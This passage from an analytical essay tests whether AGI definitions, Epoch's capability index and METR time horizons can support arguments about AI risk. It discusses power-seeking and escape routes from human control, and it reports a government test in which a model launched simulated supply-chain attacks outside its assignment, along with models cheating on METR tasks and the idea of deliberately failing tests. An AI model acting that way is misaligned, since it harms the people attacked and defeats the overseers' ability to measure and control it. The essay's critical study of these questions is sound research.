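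Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" requires a wide lead, but "virtually" allows exceptions, and with any exception the overall comparison can again depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a system leads humans by 0.5 on every task except one, where it scores 0 and humans score 1. The system has the higher weighted score only if that task carries less than a third of the total weight. Someone who thinks the system can't escape without that ability could reasonably give it more than a third.

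### Over all environments, nothing dominates

An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it. Hutter had proved that AIXI, his ideal agent, is Pareto optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including doing nothing, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the property doesn't show that AIXI is better than any other agent.

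The proof builds a "buddy environment". Suppose two agents behave identically for nine turns in some environment, and on the tenth the first goes left and the second goes right. A buddy of the first agent replays the same nine turns, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left and nothing to an agent that goes right. The second agent therefore can't dominate the first. A buddy of the second agent rewards going right instead, so the first can't dominate the second either. If two agents differ only after rewards have stopped counting, they tie in every environment, and again neither dominates.

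The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that discounting keeps the total reward finite. Leike and Hutter also assume deterministic policies, but the same method works for random ones if the buddy rewards an action that one agent takes more often than the other. The theorem further assumes that the class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The proof needs less than this, because a buddy only has to store one short history and one action. A buddy is computable even if the agents aren't, and it needs only finite memory, so limiting the class to simple machines doesn't avoid the result.

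Buddy environments are artificial, and performance in most of them is of no interest, so we could leave them out and compare AI systems only on tasks that matter. But leaving a task out is like giving it a weight of zero, so we would still be choosing weights when we chose the list. If we drop environment C, the generalist dominates the specialist, and the reverse is true if we keep only C. Merging tasks also changes the result. If we average all three environments into one task, the generalist leads by 0.43 to 0.40.

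A list is still easier to defend than a set of exact weights. If one system dominates another on a long list of tasks, it does at least as well on every shorter list drawn from them. People who disagree about which tasks matter can therefore put everyone's tasks on one list, and if one system dominates on that list, they don't need to settle their disagreement.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

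*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains such a list. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on human test results.

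The tasks are often simple for people. To test memory storage, for example, a tester might mention an address and ask for it later in the day. A reasoning question asks whether Mary, who picks up a closed can of crisps in a shop, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The paper describes what a system has to be able to do and doesn't prescribe a fixed set of questions, so testers can use whatever tests are best at the time. Its results for two OpenAI models were:

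| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

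GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it dominates GPT-4. It also dominates GPT-4 on the 47 narrower scores that make up the table. We can therefore say that GPT-5 was an improvement without defending the equal weights. The growth premise needs this kind of comparison between successive systems.

Comparing machines with people is harder on this scale because it stops at the human level. A highly proficient adult gets 10% for every ability and therefore dominates GPT-5, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems are far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks. A machine that exceeded us a thousandfold at everything would get 100%, the same as one that only just matched us. So the scale can show AI catching up with people, but not the later growth that the growth premise is about.

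The total also hides what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "jagged" profile. They warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly criticizes the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90% for speed earns 9 points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next.

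Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes how they are averaged. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, punishes weaknesses more, and a harmonic mean punishes them more still. GPT-5 gets 58%, 16% and 0% on the three averages. (Fourati's ordinary average is a point higher than the original total.)

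The 16% figure depends on how Fourati handles a zero score. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a millionth. Replacing it with a hundredth would give the same profile about 39%. Fourati proposes averaging the results over a range of such means, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, but someone has to choose the range. None of these methods ranks GPT-4 above GPT-5, because GPT-4 scores no higher on any ability and these averages never fall when a score rises.

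Researchers have to choose which abilities to list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the underlying theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones. The paper then sorts the remaining ten into two groups but assigns vision and hearing to neither. Averaging only the other eight gives GPT-5 59% and GPT-4 34%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 25.

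The omission of independent action is more serious for the argument about AI risk. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could match an adult on all ten abilities and still act only when prompted.

### Naming the dangerous abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves distinguish AGI from several other strategically important types of AI, some of which could arrive before or after it. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. "Self-Sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Recursive AI would support the growth premise,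 while the other two bear more directly on the danger premise. A system might be excellent at designing its successor and poor at defending itself, or the reverse.

An argument can therefore name the abilities it needs and leave out the word "intelligence". Carlsmith comes close to this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he invites readers who dislike the word to substitute a list of cognitive abilities. He doesn't think that having many dimensions makes intelligence impossible to compare, since a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. But his main argument hardly uses the word. It concerns systems with three properties:

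- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

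Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a rough probability instead of asserting it. The premises are that by 2070 (1) it will become feasible to build such systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive to deploy; (4) some systems will seek power and cause enormous damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

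This version partly answers Müller and Cannon's question of how an instrumental system would come to look beyond its game. Carlsmith requires the system to have strategic awareness, which is that wider view. AlphaGo doesn't meet this requirement because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith also replaces the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, with a premise about how hard it will be to give systems safe objectives. Reflection on goals could still matter, but as a reason to think the task would be easier than the premise implies.

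Since Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do serious damage, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether that damage could grow until everyone is disempowered. This is a factual question that no definition of intelligence would settle.

One drawback of naming the abilities is that the phrase "some set of tasks" lets quite different systems qualify, one through hacking and another through scientific research. Carlsmith says he deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening, and that he has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The abilities that bring power also change as society and technology change. Anyone using this argument has to show that the systems they expect are the same ones they consider dangerous.

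### What uneven progress does

Suppose that an AI system could escape control in either of two ways, one requiring hacking and planning and the other requiring persuasion and long-term memory. Suppose also that the level of the best humans is enough for each, and that AI reaches this level in the following years:

| Ability | Hacking | Planning | Persuasion | Long-term memory | Musical judgement |
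|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Each route opens when AI gains the last ability it requires, so the route that needs hacking and planning would open in year 4, and the one that needs persuasion and memory in year 15. AI wouldn't match the best humans on the whole list until year 20, when it caught up in musical judgement. If the growth premise requires dominance, uneven progress makes it true later, or perhaps never. The danger could come much sooner, because one open route is enough.

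Requiring dominance therefore makes the danger premise easier to defend, since a system that dominates the best humans has every ability on both routes. But it also makes the growth premise much stronger than the danger requires. Someone could refute that premise by pointing to AI's poor musical judgement, without showing that people are safe from AI.

Uneven abilities can also protect us. If every route required following a plan for weeks, a system that couldn't store new memories would fail however good it was at mathematics. Developers often get around this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that this one is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair reason to deny a model credit for memory. But for the danger premise, a plan in a file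 is as good as one in the model if the system can use it for long enough, and an escape that took an hour wouldn't require weeks of memory.

Systems can also make up for one another's weaknesses. In the example with three environments, a pair that left C to the specialist and the other two to the generalist would have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0, and would dominate either system alone. Carlsmith allows for this by counting many smaller systems working together as one. But people combine their strengths in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately compare AI with one educated adult rather than with everyone's combined knowledge and skills. A system trying to escape would face organizations full of specialists, so dominating one adult is much weaker evidence of danger than dominating those organizations.

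An argument that avoids the word "intelligence" can still equivocate. Someone might support the growth premise with progress in mathematics and coding, then support the danger premise by describing what a system that excelled at persuasion and hacking could do. If all abilities rose together, progress in some would be good evidence of progress in the rest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but those benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, not persuasion or hacking.

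## Can today's capability indices and time horizons do the job?

Two widely used measures each reduce an AI system's abilities to one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Unlike universal intelligence, Υ, both measures have published values for systems that people use.

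### How the index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so a test that suits one model can be too easy or too hard for another. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of school-level word problems but only 1% of a set of competition problems. GPT-5 solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of FrontierMath, a much harder set.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped curve links them:

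**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model scores 50% on average when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. Its expected score approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below D, and the slope determines how quickly. Educational testers use the same kind of curve to compare students who sat different exams.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model P scores 73% on the easier benchmark, which puts P 10 points above it, at 140. P scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark is 10 points above P, at 150. Model Q scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so Q is also at 150. Q never took the easier benchmark, but we can place Q 10 points ahead of P and predict that it would score about 88% on that benchmark.

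Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither release dates nor computing power, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose roughly linearly over time.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 50 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

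What a point is worth in test results depends on the benchmark. Epoch compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Each extra point raises the ratio of marks won to marks lost by about 8% on WeirdML and about 23% on ARC-AGI.

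In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives each model a range of plausible values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new uncertainty estimates as better justified than the old ones. The new version can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of replacement values affects the results.

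Epoch AI gives these values and 90% intervals, among others:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
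| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The intervals for the last three overlap almost completely, so the index is little help in judging which is best. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure uses a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, for which researchers first timed skilled people on each task. If one expert succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because METR takes the geometric mean (the square root of 1 × 4). An expert who fails doesn't affect the figure.

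AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs per task. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success on a task to the time humans take to complete it. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the agent's chance of success is 50% and 80%. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so each doubling of a task's length has the same effect on the odds of success.

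Suppose that an agent has even odds on two-hour tasks, and that its odds halve whenever the length doubles:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean the agent can replace an employee for two hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, like freelancers, and someone who already knows the project could do more in the same time.

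OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in the 2025 paper, and METR later estimated GPT-5's at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had noted in January that its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

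Cheating has become another obstacle. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR scored the runs in which the model cheated in different ways, and it doesn't call any of them robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

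### Is one dimension enough?

Epoch's formula assumes that a model with higher capability than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If this strong assumption were exactly right, no choice of positive weights could change the ranking.

For language models it is roughly right. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted scores with actual ones, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, an image-based test. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

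*Principal component analysis* looks for such patterns. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half of the variation. This component's weights are all positive and fairly even, so it looks like general ability.

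The second component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which suggests that the component reflects what Anthropic chose to work on.

Other analyses differ on the number of dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found one dominant component, but on only five benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which have to cover most of the relevant abilities before an analysis can reveal their structure. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for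 people.

Timing can also make abilities look more closely connected than they are. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of all ages because both increase with age, but we'd expect little correlation among seven-year-olds. Newer AI models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse results over many years will show higher correlations for this reason. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the correlations reflected only shared skills, we would expect the reverse. Epoch AI cautions that these correlations depend heavily on which models took which tests.

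Even a real general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Epoch takes the second component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

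Benchmark tables look much the same in a deep world as in a contingent one, but the argument for AI risk differs between them. In a deep world, rising scores in mathematics and coding are evidence that models are also getting better at persuasion. In a contingent world, models get better at persuasion only if someone trains them for it, so we would have to test it separately.

The assumption of one dimension also fails when we add people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single capability score for a person can fit both results, because under the formula, a test-taker who scores higher than another on one benchmark cannot score lower than them on a different one. Epoch's published index therefore has no human level for AI systems to exceed.

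### Is progress accelerating?

Some versions of the growth premise predict that progress will accelerate as AI systems start to improve themselves. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration in their data and found a change in April 2024, when the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 is at 2.65). The new rate was 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

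They also tried their method on artificial data. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

An acceleration in 2024 could have come from reasoning models rather than self-improvement. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived around the same time. Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this technique. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points in 13 months, a similar pace. On this scale, progress appears to have moved to a faster but steady rate rather than continuing to accelerate.

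As with Hutter's chess programs, the same progress can look linear or explosive depending on the measure. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, if a developer's models gained a steady 10 points a year, their time horizons would grow from 1 hour to 4 hours to 16 hours over two years.

Epoch treats its scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and regards changes in the slope as real changes in pace. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This seems right, because if we stretched the upper part of the index and adjusted the S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark scores to match, every predicted score would stay the same but recent progress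 would look faster. Epoch's curve is reasonable because it is simple and fits well, but a good fit doesn't show that equal intervals are equal amounts of intelligence.

Hours have a true zero, but they measure the length of tasks rather than the agent's ability. Suppose an agent improves on long tasks until it succeeds 60% of the time at every length. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% time horizon is infinite, even though it fails two tasks in five. Its success rate never reaches 80% either, so it has no 80% horizon. A time horizon can therefore rise sharply because the agent's success depends less on task length, without the agent becoming unlimited in any other sense.

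We also can't tell from METR's time horizons what would count as human level. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, leaving out failed attempts. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that took successful experts 16 hours. To say whether the agent or the experts are better at such tasks, we would need to know how often the experts fail.

### Do higher scores speed up research?

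The index provides some evidence about how much of the growth in capability comes from better methods rather than bigger computers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. With computing power held fixed, better methods would raise capability by around 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the overall trend. But these estimates don't distinguish methods found by people from those found by AI systems, and the growth premise's self-improvement mechanism depends on that distinction.

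Anthropic has published more direct evidence. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index rose by only 7.5 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Fable 5 in June. So a modest, steady rise on the index can accompany a large change in what a model does at work, at least by Anthropic's count, which relied on its own models as raters.

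However, the share of a project's work that AI can do differs from how much it speeds the project up. Suppose that AI could instantly do steps that take 26% of a research project's time, and that all the project's steps must be done in sequence. The project would run only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Software development shows a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something besides writing code was evidently limiting releases too.

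A rising index supports the claim that AI systems are getting better at what benchmarks test. To support the claim that they will soon improve themselves much faster, we would need to measure how quickly research gets done with and without them.

### What do the scores tell us about danger?

Epoch's general index includes few tests of specific hazards, and Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may score low on it despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes a Cyber index, which uses many cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Someone worried about attacks on computer networks would do better to look at the Cyber index or tests of attacks.

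The UK AI Security Institute runs such tests, and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on one of them. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack without being asked, on simulated targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

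The two models are about six points apart on Epoch's index, but one's rate of attacks was more than four times the other's. We can't derive a rule from two models, but nobody could have predicted the difference in attack rates from the difference in index scores. The attack rate depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do, while the index is supposed to reflect only what it can do. A model with Astra's skills that reliably kept to its assignment would have had an attack rate of zero.

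Neither Epoch's formula nor METR's curve includes a system's goals. One advantage is that a system can't score higher just by wanting good ends, so both measures are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But a system still has to try in order to score well. A capable system that deliberately failed its tests would get a low score, much as a paperclip maximizer that ignores reward gets a low Υ. GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons show that it is already hard to measure ability separately from a system's behaviour during the test.

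Like Υ, neither measure covers access, and no one opposes the agent in the tasks. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the result. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. An escape from human control would be a very messy task, since people would try to stop it.

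The 50% threshold is much too low for a system that gets only one chance, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. But a system might run many copies of itself. If ten copies each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time.

But the chances aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies would help only with the mixed third, so even a very large number would complete only about two-thirds of the tasks. Failed attempts might also alert the operators.

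A time horizon is also specific to the kind of work it was measured on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Someone changes the meaning of "time horizon" if they support the growth premise with a 16-hour horizon in software, then argue for danger by imagining a system that can spend 16 hours manipulating its overseers.

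### Are the benchmarks just the convenient ones?

A broader objection is that both measures depend on tests that researchers chose partly for practical reasons. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, but those it runs itself must also be simple to run. Every benchmark in the index needs a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism.

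The selection of benchmarks works like a set of weights. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, although the questions and answers wouldn't change. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should start from an explicit theory of capability and say how they think an ability produces the test results. Epoch's formula is a very simple theory of this kind. Its makers chose a single number for simplicity, while stating that one number can't really capture capabilities.

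Defenders of capability indices can reply that an index doesn't have to be a complete theory to make good predictions. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checking it against the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few.

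This is a good reply for predictions close to the data. An index that combines flawed tests can predict better than most of them alone, because their separate errors partly cancel. But METR's tasks are mostly about software and, like the tests in the index, have clear automatic scores. Both measures also rise with release date. The result shows that performance on some convenient tests predicts performance on others.

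Predictions become much less certain outside that range. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to October 2028 and get a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval assumes the trend won't change, though they say it could. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, which is far below even the interval's lower end.

Predicting danger is harder still. People learned to trust barometers by comparing their readings with thousands of storms. To calibrate an index the same way, researchers would need many cases in which systems with known scores tried to escape human control, some successfully. They can collect such cases in simulations, as the UK AI Security Institute does for cyberattacks, and could then estimate how the success rate changes with the index. That would quantify the linking premise, but only for opponents and defences like those in the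 simulations.
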